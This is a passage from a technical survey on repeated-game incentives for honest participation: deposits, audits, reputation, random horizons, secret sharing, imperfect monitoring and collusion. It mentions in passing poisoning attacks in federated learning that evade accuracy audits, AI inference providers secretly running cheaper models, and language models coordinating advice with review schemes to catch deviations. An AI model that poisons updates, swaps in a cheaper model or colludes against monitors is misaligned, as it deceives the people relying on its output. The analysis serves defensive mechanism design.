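The participant is honest in rounds 1 to 8 and cheats in rounds 9 and 10. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, backward induction does not eliminate cooperation in the earlier rounds, because expulsion changes what happens to the participant in later rounds.

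The participant stays honest in round 8 partly because it could lose the chance to cheat later. If it had only its ordinary pay to lose, the two remaining rounds would be worth 2, and a 50 percent risk of losing them would not outweigh the 2.8 gained by cheating. A defender who counted only lost pay would expect the participant to stop being honest after round 4.

This participant cheats in the last two rounds, however long the game is. But if the detection probability d falls to 0.1, the participant cheats in the last 13 rounds of a long game, and so in every round of a ten-round one.

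A refundable deposit removes the cheating at the end. The participant hands over an amount D at the start and gets it back after the last round, unless the defender has caught it cheating. Cheating in round 10 then carries an expected loss of d × D, so the participant is indifferent in that round if D equals g/d, which is 2.8/0.5 = 5.6, and strictly prefers honesty if D is larger. In earlier rounds, cheating also risks future pay, so the incentive to be honest is stronger.

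The same ratio appears in the one-round inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the equilibrium inspection rate as the gain from crime divided by the penalty.

The deposit can be large. In the example, it is more than half of the 10 that an honest participant earns, and with d = 0.1 it would have to be 28. For smaller amounts, the defender could replace the deposit by withholding pay until the end. If the defender kept back 5.6 of the 10 and paid it only to participants it had never caught, nobody would need to put up their own money. But the defender cannot withhold 28 from someone who earns 10. For ordinary employment, Akerlof and Katz (1989) found in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* that pay that rises over time is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted at the start.

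If a detected cheat also loses its gain, the deposit has to exceed only g(1 − d)/d, or 2.8 in the example, rather than g/d. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for holding firms in a supply chain to account for false reports, derives both thresholds and recommends g/d when nobody can recover the gain.

Choosing the wrong version matters most when detection is likely, because the two versions are almost the same at low detection rates. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service for running AI models with checkable results, uses the version in which a detected cheat keeps nothing. It concludes that cheating loses money at any reasonable rate of challenge. But the rate needed depends on the deposit. With a 1 percent chance of a challenge, the amount forfeited has to be 99 times the gain.

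### Audits and forfeits that really happen

The deposit rule works only if the defender audits as often as it says it will and keeps the deposit when it finds cheating. A defender that decides each round whether to audit will be tempted to stop, as in the vehicle game. If it does, d is 0 and no deposit is large enough to deter cheating.

Software can supply part of the commitment. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks where independent providers use their own equipment to offer services such as data storage or wireless coverage. Their deposits sit in a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. The threat of forfeiture is credible because the program carries it out even if nobody would still want to. But the program can act only on the audit reports it receives, and Qazi assumes that the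 auditors are truthful. Someone also has to pay the auditors. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network computations done by outside suppliers, funds random audits from user fees so that it doesn't have to rely on volunteers to look for cheating.

Audits can also be wrong. Suppose that an honest participant fails an audit 5 percent of the time and a cheat 50 percent of the time. Cheating then adds only 45 percentage points to the risk of forfeiture. Qazi calls this difference the detection gap and divides the gain from cheating by it to find the required deposit. In the ten-round example, this raises the deposit to 2.8/0.45, or about 6.2. An honest participant would have a 40 percent chance of losing the deposit within ten rounds. If the defender audits half as often, the gap halves and the deposit has to double.

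Qazi's own model has no last round and discounts later payoffs. In this model, honesty is an equilibrium if and only if the forfeit plus the discounted loss of future income is at least the largest ratio of gain to detection gap. The condition uses the largest ratio rather than the average because a provider's costs vary and the provider knows them before acting. It may therefore be honest on ordinary days and still cheat when honest work is unusually expensive.

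No deposit can deter a profitable way of cheating that does not raise the chance of failing an audit. Poisoning attacks are nearly such a case. Against the clean-label attack of Sagduyu and colleagues, an audit that measured only accuracy on unaltered messages would have failed attackers hardly more often than honest participants, so the rule would have required an enormous deposit. The first priority for a deposit scheme in federated learning is therefore a test that distinguishes poisoned updates from honest ones, rather than a larger deposit.

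False alarms give defenders a reason to take only part of a deposit at a time, but this can leave too little to deter further cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, examine services that answer queries with an AI model and can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. Suppose that in our example the deposit is 11.2, and the defender takes half of the remaining deposit each time it catches a cheat but expels nobody. In the first round, the expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8, the same as the gain, so the deposit passes the one-round test. After one forfeit, only 5.6 remains and the expected loss falls to 1.4, so cheating becomes profitable. Over two rounds, cheating both times earns an expected 0.7 more than honesty.

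Shang and colleagues find the same gap in an infinitely repeated game with discounting, and show that taking the whole deposit closes it. In their simulations, every cheating strategy they tried lost money under full forfeiture, but each false alarm also took an honest provider's entire deposit. Qazi instead requires providers to top up their deposits after every forfeit before they may continue, which keeps the penalty the same size as long as they have the money.

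The defender must hold the deposit until it has finished auditing the last round, or nothing will deter cheating in that round. Shang and colleagues propose a design in which a provider's deposit stays at risk for a set number of rounds after the provider asks to leave, although the amount at risk shrinks steadily. Expulsion deters cheating only if a participant cannot rejoin cheaply under a new name. In the example, a participant who could rejoin for free would cheat in all ten rounds if there were no deposit, but the threat of losing the deposit of 5.6 is enough on its own to deter it.

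An attacker with many accounts can be easier or harder to deter than one with a single account. If k accounts share one gain and all lose their deposits when detected, each deposit can be 1/k the size a single account would need, according to *ECO/CPO-DAG*. But accounts that cover for one another lower the chance of detection, so each deposit must be larger.

All these calculations assume that participants care about expected money. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) explicitly assumes that players are risk-neutral and that every outcome has a price. Under these assumptions, the largest penalty must grow in proportion to the safety margin, which is the amount a cheat should expect to lose. In our example, the deposit must rise from 5.6 to 7.6 for cheating to lose 1 on average instead of breaking even. The model does not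 cover an attacker who wants to do damage and does not mind the cost, and a deposit only makes that attack more expensive.

### Auditing many workers at once

A defender with several participants can audit less by comparing their answers. *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015) models a computer, the master, that sends the same task over the internet to n workers in each round. A worker can do the computation or save the effort by returning a false answer. With probability p, the master verifies the answers, pays the honest workers and fines the cheaters. Otherwise, it accepts the majority's answer and pays whoever gave it. The fine for each cheater is proportional to the number of cheaters caught in that round. All cheaters are assumed to return the same false answer, which is the worst case for the master.

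In the simpler version of the scheme, workers start out honest, and the master tells them how many different answers it received. If there was more than one, they all cheat from then on, which punishes the worker who broke ranks. The scheme needs an audit probability in the range

cost/(pay + fine × ⌈n/2⌉) < p < (pay + cost)/(2 × pay + n × fine),

where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. For nine workers, with pay of 1, a computing cost of 0.1 and a fine of 1 per cheat, the range runs from about 1.7 to 10 percent. The upper limit may seem odd, but it is there to make the punishment work. If the master audited more often, a worker whose colleagues were all cheating might do better to return to honest work.

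Fernández Anta and colleagues model a long-running system as an infinitely repeated game in which workers do not know when their participation will end, and they rely on a folk theorem for Nash equilibria. The all-honest result needs neither the indefinite horizon nor the theorem. A worker who cheats alone is outvoted and gets nothing or pays a fine, while an honest worker earns 0.9. Honesty is therefore already an equilibrium of the stage game, so it can last through a known final round without punishment by other workers.

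The audits matter because workers might cheat together. If five of the nine return the same false answer, they win the vote, and without audits each would earn 1 instead of 0.9. With audits, each expects (1 − p) − 5p, which is less than 0.9 once p exceeds 1.7 percent, the lower limit of the range. Larger groups are easier to deter because each member's fine is higher. Above that limit, no group gains by agreeing on a false answer, which is a stronger guarantee than Nash equilibrium gives. This guarantee depends on a fine that grows with the number of cheats, and Fernández Anta and colleagues leave constant fines as an open question.

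Their second version, the one they simulated, lets workers randomise. Workers agree to cheat 10 percent of the time, and the master audits with probability 0.17, just above the 1/6 that the theory requires for the chosen payments. Workers punish their colleagues if the number of false answers is improbably high or low, so in principle they can punish too much honesty. The simulations ran for 200 rounds with 9, 27 or 81 workers, of whom just over half began by cheating at least half the time. The master got the right answer at least about as often as under an earlier scheme based on reinforcement learning. It also got the right answer much more often than under a scheme designed for single rounds, which audited more than twice as much.

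These results are better evidence about detecting a deviation than about deterring one, because the simulated workers automatically returned to the agreed rate after one round of punishment. The agreed rate also depends on workers not knowing which round is the last. When colleagues cheat only 10 percent of the time, a false answer almost never wins the vote, so a worker who knew it was the last round would do better to answer honestly.

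## Reputation, doubt and an uncertain end

Deposits and announced audits work because the defender is committed to carrying them out. A defender without such a commitment may still deter attacks if attackers are unsure how it will respond. A participant may also stay honest if it cannot tell which round is the last.

### The chain-store game

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain of shops that faces a series of possible competitors, one after another. In security terms, one defender meets T challengers in turn. Each challenger decides whether to attack, and after an attack the defender either fights or gives way. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, where b lies between 0 and 1 and a is above 1:

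| | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | a |
| Attack, defender gives way | b | 0 |
| Attack, defender fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Fighting hurts both sides, and in the last round the defender has no later challenger to deter, so it gives way. By backward induction, every challenger attacks and the defender never fights. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which the defender would fight any attack and nobody attacks, but the defender's threat is not credible, like the attacker's threat in the vehicle game.

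In a 1974 working paper on the game, Selten called the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour disturbing. He concluded that explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality.

### A small chance of a tough defender

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and instead relaxed the assumption that the challengers know the defender's payoffs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached similar results in a companion article the same year, which allowed for a wider range of possible defenders.

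Suppose challengers assign a small probability p to the defender being "tough", meaning that it would rather fight than give way even in a single round. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs in the table. The defender knows which type it is. Challengers see all earlier moves and use them to revise p. The solution is a sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with hidden information. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every point onwards, given beliefs that fit the strategies and the moves so far.

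A tough defender always fights, so a defender that gives way once reveals that it is weak, and every later challenger attacks. With many rounds to go, a weak defender therefore prefers to fight, losing 1 now to keep earning *a* in later rounds. Challengers expect this and stay away.

With n rounds left, counting the current one, a challenger stays out if p is above b^n and attacks if p is below it. The threshold is a power of b because of how beliefs change. A challenger is willing to attack only if the chance of a fight is at most b, so each time the defender fights, the estimated probability that it is tough rises by a factor of at least 1/b. This can happen only a limited number of times before the estimate is too high for anyone to attack.

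With b = 0.5, p = 0.01 and 20 rounds, the first 14 rounds are free of attack, because p lies between 0.5^7 (about 0.008) and 0.5^6 (about 0.016). A longer game only adds safe rounds at the start. Cutting p to 0.001 exposes only three more rounds to attack.

From round 15 on, a weak defender randomises. If it is attacked with n rounds left, it fights with probability

p(1 − b^(n−1)) / ((1 − p)b^(n−1)).

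This is just often enough for a fight to raise the challengers' estimate to b^(n−1), where the next challenger is indifferent. That challenger stays out with probability 1/a, which on average makes up for the 1 the defender lost by fighting. The table shows a game in which every challenger from round 15 on attacks and the defender fights each time until the last round.

| Round | Threshold b^n | Estimated chance of a tough defender | Challenger | Chance that a weak defender fights |
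|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.008 | 0.01 | Stays out | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.016 | 0.01 | Attacks | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.031 | Indifferent | 0.48 |
| 17 | 0.063 | 0.063 | Indifferent | 0.47 |
| 18 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Indifferent | 0.43 |
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Indifferent | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | 0 |

Most games do not get that far. The defender yields to the attack in round 15 with probability 0.68, and then all five remaining challengers attack too.

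For honesty in all 20 rounds, p would have to be at least b, so in this example the probability that the defender is tough would have to be at least one half. Reputation also protects poorly against lucrative attacks. With b = 0.9 and p = 0.01, challengers stay out only while at least 44 rounds remain. In a 20-round game the first challenger attacks, and the defender fights with a probability of only about 7 percent.

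The defender must also care enough about the future. A weak defender gives way to the first attack if it values the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the current one. Later challengers must also be able to see how the defender responded to earlier ones, which is doubtful when attacks are designed to go unnoticed.

Unlike the folk theorems, this model gives a fairly specific prediction. Other sequential equilibria exist, but some require challengers to treat a fight as evidence of weakness. Once Kreps and Wilson exclude such beliefs, the remaining equilibria all produce the same play, except at borderline values of p.

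### Doubt in the prisoner's dilemma

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues applied the same idea to cooperation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). They relaxed the assumption that both players are known to be rational. One player, Bob, assigns a small probability q to the possibility that the other, Ann, can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Bob's previous move.

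Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual cheating, while a lone cheater gets 1.5 and the victim gets −1. If a rational Ann cheats when tit-for-tat would cooperate, Bob learns that she is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both players get 0 in every later round. Bob can cooperate until Ann cheats and then cheat for good. With n rounds left, this earns him at least qn − 1 on average, because he risks losing 1 for a chance q of n cooperative rounds. Ann can share in those gains by imitating tit-for-tat, so she does while enough rounds remain.

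Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another, they cooperate throughout the early part of the game. With these payoffs, the proof guarantees cooperation while more than 1 + (7 + 2q)/q rounds remain. For q = 0.01 that is 703 rounds, so the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation in a game of a few hundred rounds. The limit is loose, however. When Bob is almost certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, the formula still allows cheating in the last ten rounds, although Kreps and colleagues would expect it only in the final round.

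The same 1 percent of doubt can guarantee long cooperation, merely permit it or have no effect, depending on what the players are unsure about. Suppose Bob instead thinks Ann might have different stage payoffs and enjoy mutual cooperation, while Bob's own payoffs are known. Then the only sequential equilibrium has both players cheating in every round. If each player has this doubt about the other, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there is also one without it.

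Kreps and Wilson themselves suspect that an analyst could obtain almost any prediction by choosing the doubt cleverly, and they add that game theory does not help in choosing it. A reputation argument is therefore only as good as the evidence for the unusual type it relies on. Such evidence might exist for a defender if some operators are known to have automatic responses they cannot switch off. It is harder to say why an attacker should believe that some defenders simply enjoy fighting.

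Even if every challenger knows that the defender is weak, each may be unsure whether the others know it. Kreps and Wilson report that this uncertainty can be enough to sustain a reputation, because the defender may fight to influence challengers who might still be in doubt. Backward induction fails unless the defender's weakness is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

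### What a good record is worth

Reputation can also help an attacker. A rational Ann cooperates for most of the game because this lets her cheat profitably near the end. Bob learns nothing about her during the cooperative phase, since both possible Anns behave the same way. If q is 1 percent at the start, it is still 1 percent after a thousand cooperative rounds.

This is a problem for any server that trusts participants more as their clean record grows. A clean record rules out attackers who cannot wait, but a patient attacker can build the same record as an honest participant. If a longer record also gives a participant's updates more weight, an attacker gains more by waiting. The early rounds are still honest, which is a benefit if each round has value of its own. The benefit is smaller if the final model is what matters, since a late poisoned update leaves little time for honest updates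 to dilute it.

An attacker who meets the same defender repeatedly can also build a reputation for persistence. Kreps and Wilson analyse a game in which the attacker, too, may be a strong type that gains from attacking even when the defender fights. Each side then has a reason to keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. A damaging fight can occur even when both sides are almost certainly weak.

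They solve a version in which time runs continuously. Which side is more likely to give in at the start depends on whether the probability of a strong attacker is above or below p^c, where c = b/((1 − b)a). With a = 2, b = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1. If the attacker is strong with probability 0.01, it gives up immediately 90 percent of the time, and otherwise a war of attrition begins. If that probability were above 0.1, the defender might give way at once instead. A larger a raises the threshold, so a defender with more to gain from peace is in a stronger position.

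### Players who ignore small gains or cannot count

Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, relaxed the assumption that players pursue every gain, however small. Suppose both players in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma with Sorin's payoffs cooperate until someone cheats and then cheat for good. The best deviation, cheating only in round 100, earns 301 instead of 300. That is a gain of 0.01 per round, so players who ignore gains of that size can cooperate to the end.

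Radner found that if an industry lasts long enough relative to its number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. By analogy, approximate equilibria seem less likely to sustain honest participation in a system with thousands of participants and few rounds.

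The result also depends on when the players measure the gain. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, propose a stricter test that evaluates a deviation at the moment the player makes it. In round 100, cheating raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4, which is hardly negligible to someone deciding in that round. The vehicle game's threats also fail this test, because carrying them out lowers the attacker's payoff by too much to ignore.

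Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) keeps exact maximisation and complete information but limits how complex a strategy may be. A strategy's complexity is the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out, as Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. An automaton is a simple machine whose current state determines its action, and whose next state depends on its current state and the other player's action.

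A machine that plays tit-for-tat needs only two states, while one that cooperates 99 times with a cooperative partner and then cheats needs 100, because it has to count the rounds. If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can wait until round 100 to cheat. Cheating earlier gains 1 but loses 2 in each remaining round if the other player responds by cheating in all of them. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium among such machines, even though both players know how many rounds there are.

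Computer programs can easily count, since ten bits of memory distinguish 1,024 states. But cooperation can be possible even when the limit on complexity is much looser than that. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman (1998) shows that it is enough for one player's limit to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs then approach the whole range of feasible and individually rational payoffs. That range includes the payoff from constant cheating, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible without predicting it.

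### An end that nobody can foresee

Backward induction requires the horizon T to be common knowledge, and a tiny departure from this can make it fail. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, considers players who always know T to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly. They usually also know that the other player knows it, and so on through many levels, but not all. Any feasible and individually rational outcome of a one-round game can then be approximated by a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some finitely repeated version.

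*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) gives a simple example. One player receives the true number of rounds, R, and the other receives R − 5, but neither knows which number it has. A player who receives 20 knows that the game lasts either 20 or 25 rounds. Both players know that the game is finite, yet cooperation until the second-to-last round is a subgame-perfect outcome, as is cheating throughout. Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, obtains a similar result when each player knows an upper limit on the game's length but thinks that the other may overestimate it.

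A system designer can go further and make the end random. This takes the game outside the strict definition of finite repetition, since T is no longer fixed, but the game still ends with certainty. Suppose that after each round it continues with probability c. Take the participant from the deposit example, who earns w = 1 a round, can gain g = 2.8 by cheating, and faces expulsion with probability d = 0.5 when it does. An honest participant expects to earn cw/(1 − c) after the current round. Cheating puts that amount at risk, so honesty is subgame-perfect if

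g ≤ d × cw/(1 − c), or equivalently c ≥ g/(g + dw).

Here c must be at least 2.8/3.3, or about 0.85. At that value, expected future pay is 5.6, exactly the deposit needed with a known end, so future income in effect serves as the deposit. A game with c = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and the participant is honest throughout. In a game of exactly ten rounds, it cheats in the last two.

Weaker detection requires a higher continuation probability c, just as it required larger deposits. If d falls to 0.1, c must be at least 0.966, which means the game must last at least 29 rounds on average.

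Setting a maximum length allows some cheating to return. With c = 0.9 and a known limit of 20 rounds, the participant cheats in rounds 18 to 20 if the game lasts that long, which happens about one time in six. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same limit would eliminate cooperation entirely. The end must also be hard to predict. If a server stops training when the model stops improving, a participant who can watch the model's progress may be able to predict the last round. A participant who has decided to leave knows its own last round regardless of when the server stops, so a random end does not deter it from cheating in that round, though a deposit still does.

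### Hiding the last round

Cryptographers met the same problem in secret sharing, where a dealer splits a secret such as a key into shares. Any m of the n participants can recover the secret by pooling their shares, but fewer than m learn nothing. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assumed that each participant wants first to learn the secret and second for as few others as possible to learn it. If all participants are supposed to send their shares at the same time, each has a reason to hold back, because sending a share never helps the sender and may help the others.

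Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a commonly known limit on its running time solves this problem. They require a Nash equilibrium that survives when players repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This process eliminates sending shares in any round, by an argument like backward induction. They point out that the impossibility does not hold if the requirement is instead a subgame-perfect or sequential equilibrium.

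Their solution makes the number of rounds random. In the version for three participants, each secretly tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. They then exchange messages that reveal only whether the number of heads is odd. If it is odd, everyone with heads sends their share. If all three have heads, everyone learns the secret. If only one does, nobody learns anything from the single share, and the dealer issues new shares so they can try again. The dealer does the same whenever the number of heads is even. If someone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

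A participant due to send a share does not know whether the other two are about to send theirs. The probability that they are is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 5, learning it together 1, and not learning it 0. The participant then has no incentive to withhold if this probability is at most 1/5, so α can be at most 1/3. The protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average, or 135 at α = 1/3.

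*Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) describes a simpler method. In each attempt, the dealer shares the real secret with probability β and otherwise shares a fake one. Participants can recognise a fake only after pooling their shares. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium if a participant values learning the secret together more than a gamble with probability β of learning it alone and otherwise learning nothing. With the same values, β must be below 1/5, so the participants need slightly more than five attempts on average. The method also works for two participants, which Halpern and Teague had claimed was impossible. Gordon and Katz trace the error to an unstated assumption that the dealer always sends shares of the real secret.

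In both protocols, everyone is honest in every round reached, including the last, because nobody can recognise the last round until it is over. Both need a reasonable estimate of how much participants would value learning the secret alone, since the more they value it, the smaller α or β must be. Both also require simultaneous messages, because otherwise each participant would wait to see the others' shares. Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, obtain an approximate equilibrium without simultaneity. Gordon and Katz consider only participants who deviate alone. If two participants secretly pooled their shares in a three-person scheme, they would still need the third share, but in a scheme that requires only two shares they could recover the secret without the others.

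## What the equilibrium proofs assume

Most proofs that honesty is an equilibrium assume that participants can see who cheated, that cheaters act alone, and that everyone maximises a known payoff. They also assume that the players will reach that equilibrium. Each assumption can fail in a real system, and some guarantees weaken less than others when it does.

### Seeing who cheated

A threat to punish cheating works only if somebody notices the cheating. In a large system, participants may see only a noisy total, such as the accuracy of the joint model, which a single cheater hardly changes. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) proves that repetition then adds almost nothing to what the stage game allows.

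They measure a player's influence with differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. When one player changes its action, the probability of any public signal may change by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a further amount γ. Suppose that each round's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that players give the next round δ times the weight of the current one. In equilibrium, no player then passes up a gain in any round larger than

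η = (δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ).

The other players can react only to the signal, which looks much the same whether or not one player cheats, so cheating hardly raises the expected punishment. The result also holds for Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, if players react only to public signals.

For example, suppose a server publishes what 10 randomly chosen participants out of 1,000 did in each round. Each participant's action is published with probability 0.01, so ε is 0 and γ is 0.01. With δ = 0.9, no participant forgoes a gain of more than 0.09. The theorem covers infinitely repeated games, but the argument also works for games with a known end. In a ten-round game without discounting, a player in round 1 has at most 9 to lose later, so the limit is again 0.09, and it falls to 0 in the last round. The deposit rule uses the same calculation, with d = 0.01, but here it applies to every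 scheme of punishment within the game. A deposit of more than 100 times the gain would still deter cheating, because the participant could then lose more than its future payoffs.

Participants are easier to deter if the others can see what each one did. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to randomise with certain probabilities but see only the resulting actions. The players run a statistical test on every player and switch permanently to a stage equilibrium once the evidence of a deviation is strong enough. Anti-doping authorities similarly track an athlete's blood markers over time and impose sanctions if the pattern is very unlikely to be natural.

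Such tests take time, so the players have to be more patient. Suppose that a player's payoff per round is 0.8 under cooperation, 0.2 under punishment and 1 in the best possible outcome. If players could see each other's probabilities, a δ of 0.25 would be enough to sustain cooperation. If the test takes up to 20 rounds on average to catch a significant deviation, and has a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the theorem requires δ^20 to be at least 0.3, so δ must be at least about 0.94.

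Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole game, but it gives only an approximate Nash equilibrium and covers only deviations that use the same probabilities in every round. It doesn't cover a player who cheats only when its record looks good. The second version tests separate blocks of rounds. It covers every kind of deviation and gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it doesn't limit the overall risk of punishing honest players. Both versions are for infinitely repeated games, and a test that needs 20 rounds can't be completed in a ten-round game.

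In federated learning, a server that receives each update separately can test each participant, though it may still miss a well-disguised poisoned update. Some privacy schemes encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which puts it closer to the position that Pai and colleagues describe.

Even clear evidence of cheating may not reveal who cheated. In an example in *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), two firms have agreed to restrict output but see only whether the market price is high or low. A low price suggests that one of them has cheated, but not which one. Payoffs therefore stay below the efficient level, however patient the firms are.

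Players who see only their neighbours' moves also need a way to pass on what they know. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) shows that a folk theorem holds for such players if and only if the network stays connected no matter which single player is removed. This matters for vehicles that train a model with their neighbours and without a server, because a vehicle that is the only link between two groups controls what each group hears about the other.

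*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman et al., 2026) studies a harder version of this problem, in which a few language models each advise many clients, who follow the advice. The models see what clients do but not which model advised them. In one example, a planner, a burglar and a driver who carried out a robbery each name one of the other two to investigators. If each is named once, all three go free and get a payoff of 0. If two of them name the third, they get 1 each and the third gets −2.1. Each of the three models advises 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent in each of the other two.

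Suppose the models agree that planners will name burglars, burglars will name drivers and drivers will name planners. If 1 percent of burglars name the planner instead, any of the three models could be responsible. Shaki and colleagues solve this by having the models take turns under review. The model under review gives all its clients in a role the same test instruction at secret, random times. If the planners' model tells its burglars to name the planner, 10 percent of all burglars switch. If 11 percent switch, another model must be deviating too, so the others clear the planners' model and review the next one. If a model deviates often during its own review, it causes too many irregular rounds and the others punish it for a fixed period.

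If the models are patient enough, this scheme can approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each model more than its minmax payoff. The result is an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, and it requires every model to know what share of clients each one advises. It is purely theoretical and does not establish that today's language models would behave this way.

### One actor behind several players

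Strong Nash equilibrium, which rules out gains from deviation by groups as well as by single players, is often too strict a requirement. Coalition-proof equilibrium is less strict because it ignores any group deviation that some of the group's own members would then want to abandon. Fault-tolerant equilibrium requires each player's strategy to remain its best choice even if up to a given number of other players behave arbitrarily.

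*Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) shows how much these differences matter with a three-player game in which each player chooses A or B.

| Players who choose B | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
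| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose B stands for honesty. If all three players choose B, each gets 0. A player who switches to A alone gets −2, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. But if any two players switch together, they each get 1.

Two independent players might not trust each other enough to do this. Once both have switched, at least one of them can get 2 instead of 1 by going back to B, which leaves the other with −2. Coalition-proofness therefore doesn't cover these deals. But an actor who controls both players cares only about their total, which rises from 0 to 2 when both switch. A guarantee against coalitions of separate people may therefore fail against one person with two accounts. The same problem could arise with the voting workers of Fernández Anta and colleagues if there are no audits.

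Common control can also make players more cooperative. Shaki and colleagues analyse a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other player loses 5. One model advises 90 percent of the clients in each role, and a second model advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the first model advises its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the second advises its clients to cheat. The first model's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the second's lose 0.4. If every model advises clients in only one role, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game.

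### Which equilibrium to judge by

The three-player game has a second equilibrium, in which each player chooses A and gets a payoff of 1. If B represents honest participation, all three players prefer the dishonest equilibrium. Srivastava and Gujar therefore argue that a protocol should be secure in its worst equilibrium, because attackers will try to steer play toward it.

They apply this test to TRAP, a protocol for computers that keep a shared ledger and must agree on the next entry in each round. Colluding computers may try to make honest ones accept conflicting entries. TRAP offers a reward to colluders who betray the others, and its designers showed that, in a Nash equilibrium, enough of them do so to stop the attack. But when the game is repeated, the colluders can agree to attack in every round and to stop colluding for good if anyone betrays the others, the same kind of threat that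 supports cooperation in folk theorems. Srivastava and Gujar prove that this is also a Nash equilibrium if there are enough rational colluders, and that it gives them a higher payoff.

This is a very demanding test for repeated games. If the stage game has a dishonest equilibrium, repetition cannot remove it, because the players can repeat it in every round. A protocol can therefore pass only by changing the stage game, for instance through committed audits, deposits or payments for honest updates. Srivastava and Gujar do this in their own protocol, in which honest computers collect proof of conflicting signatures and the culprits lose their deposits. They show that honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do.

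A designer can still influence which equilibrium the players choose. Most participants will probably run the standard software, and if it is honest, each can expect the others to be honest too. But this does little to stop a group that coordinates in private. Poor monitoring can help here. Pai and colleagues point out that their theorem also removes bad equilibria that depend on repetition, because players who cannot detect a deviation cannot enforce a harmful agreement either.

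### Attackers who ignore their payoffs

Srivastava and Gujar also show how much a guarantee can depend on what rational participants want. Their protocol works if fewer than a quarter of the computers are Byzantine and fewer than half are Byzantine or rational. With 100 computers, it could withstand 24 Byzantine and 25 rational ones, even if they all worked together. But the guarantee holds only if the rational computers gain from conflicting entries and lose if the system stops or censors transactions.

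No protocol can guarantee agreement against a group of 34 to 49 computers that would gain from stopping the system. They can stop it just by staying silent, which looks the same as a crash. A deposit scheme therefore cannot punish them without also punishing honest computers that have lost their connection.

Byzantine models avoid this difficulty by assuming nothing about payoffs. When messages can be delayed for an unknown time, agreement is possible if fewer than a third of the computers are Byzantine. For example, if three of ten computers are Byzantine and a decision needs eight votes, the three can block it by staying silent. If it needs only six, they can vote for different decisions in two groups of honest computers that have lost contact with each other, so that both decisions get six votes. Requiring seven votes prevents both problems. If three of nine computers are Byzantine, no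 threshold works, because the three can block any decision that needs more than six votes, and six votes are too few to prevent conflicting decisions.

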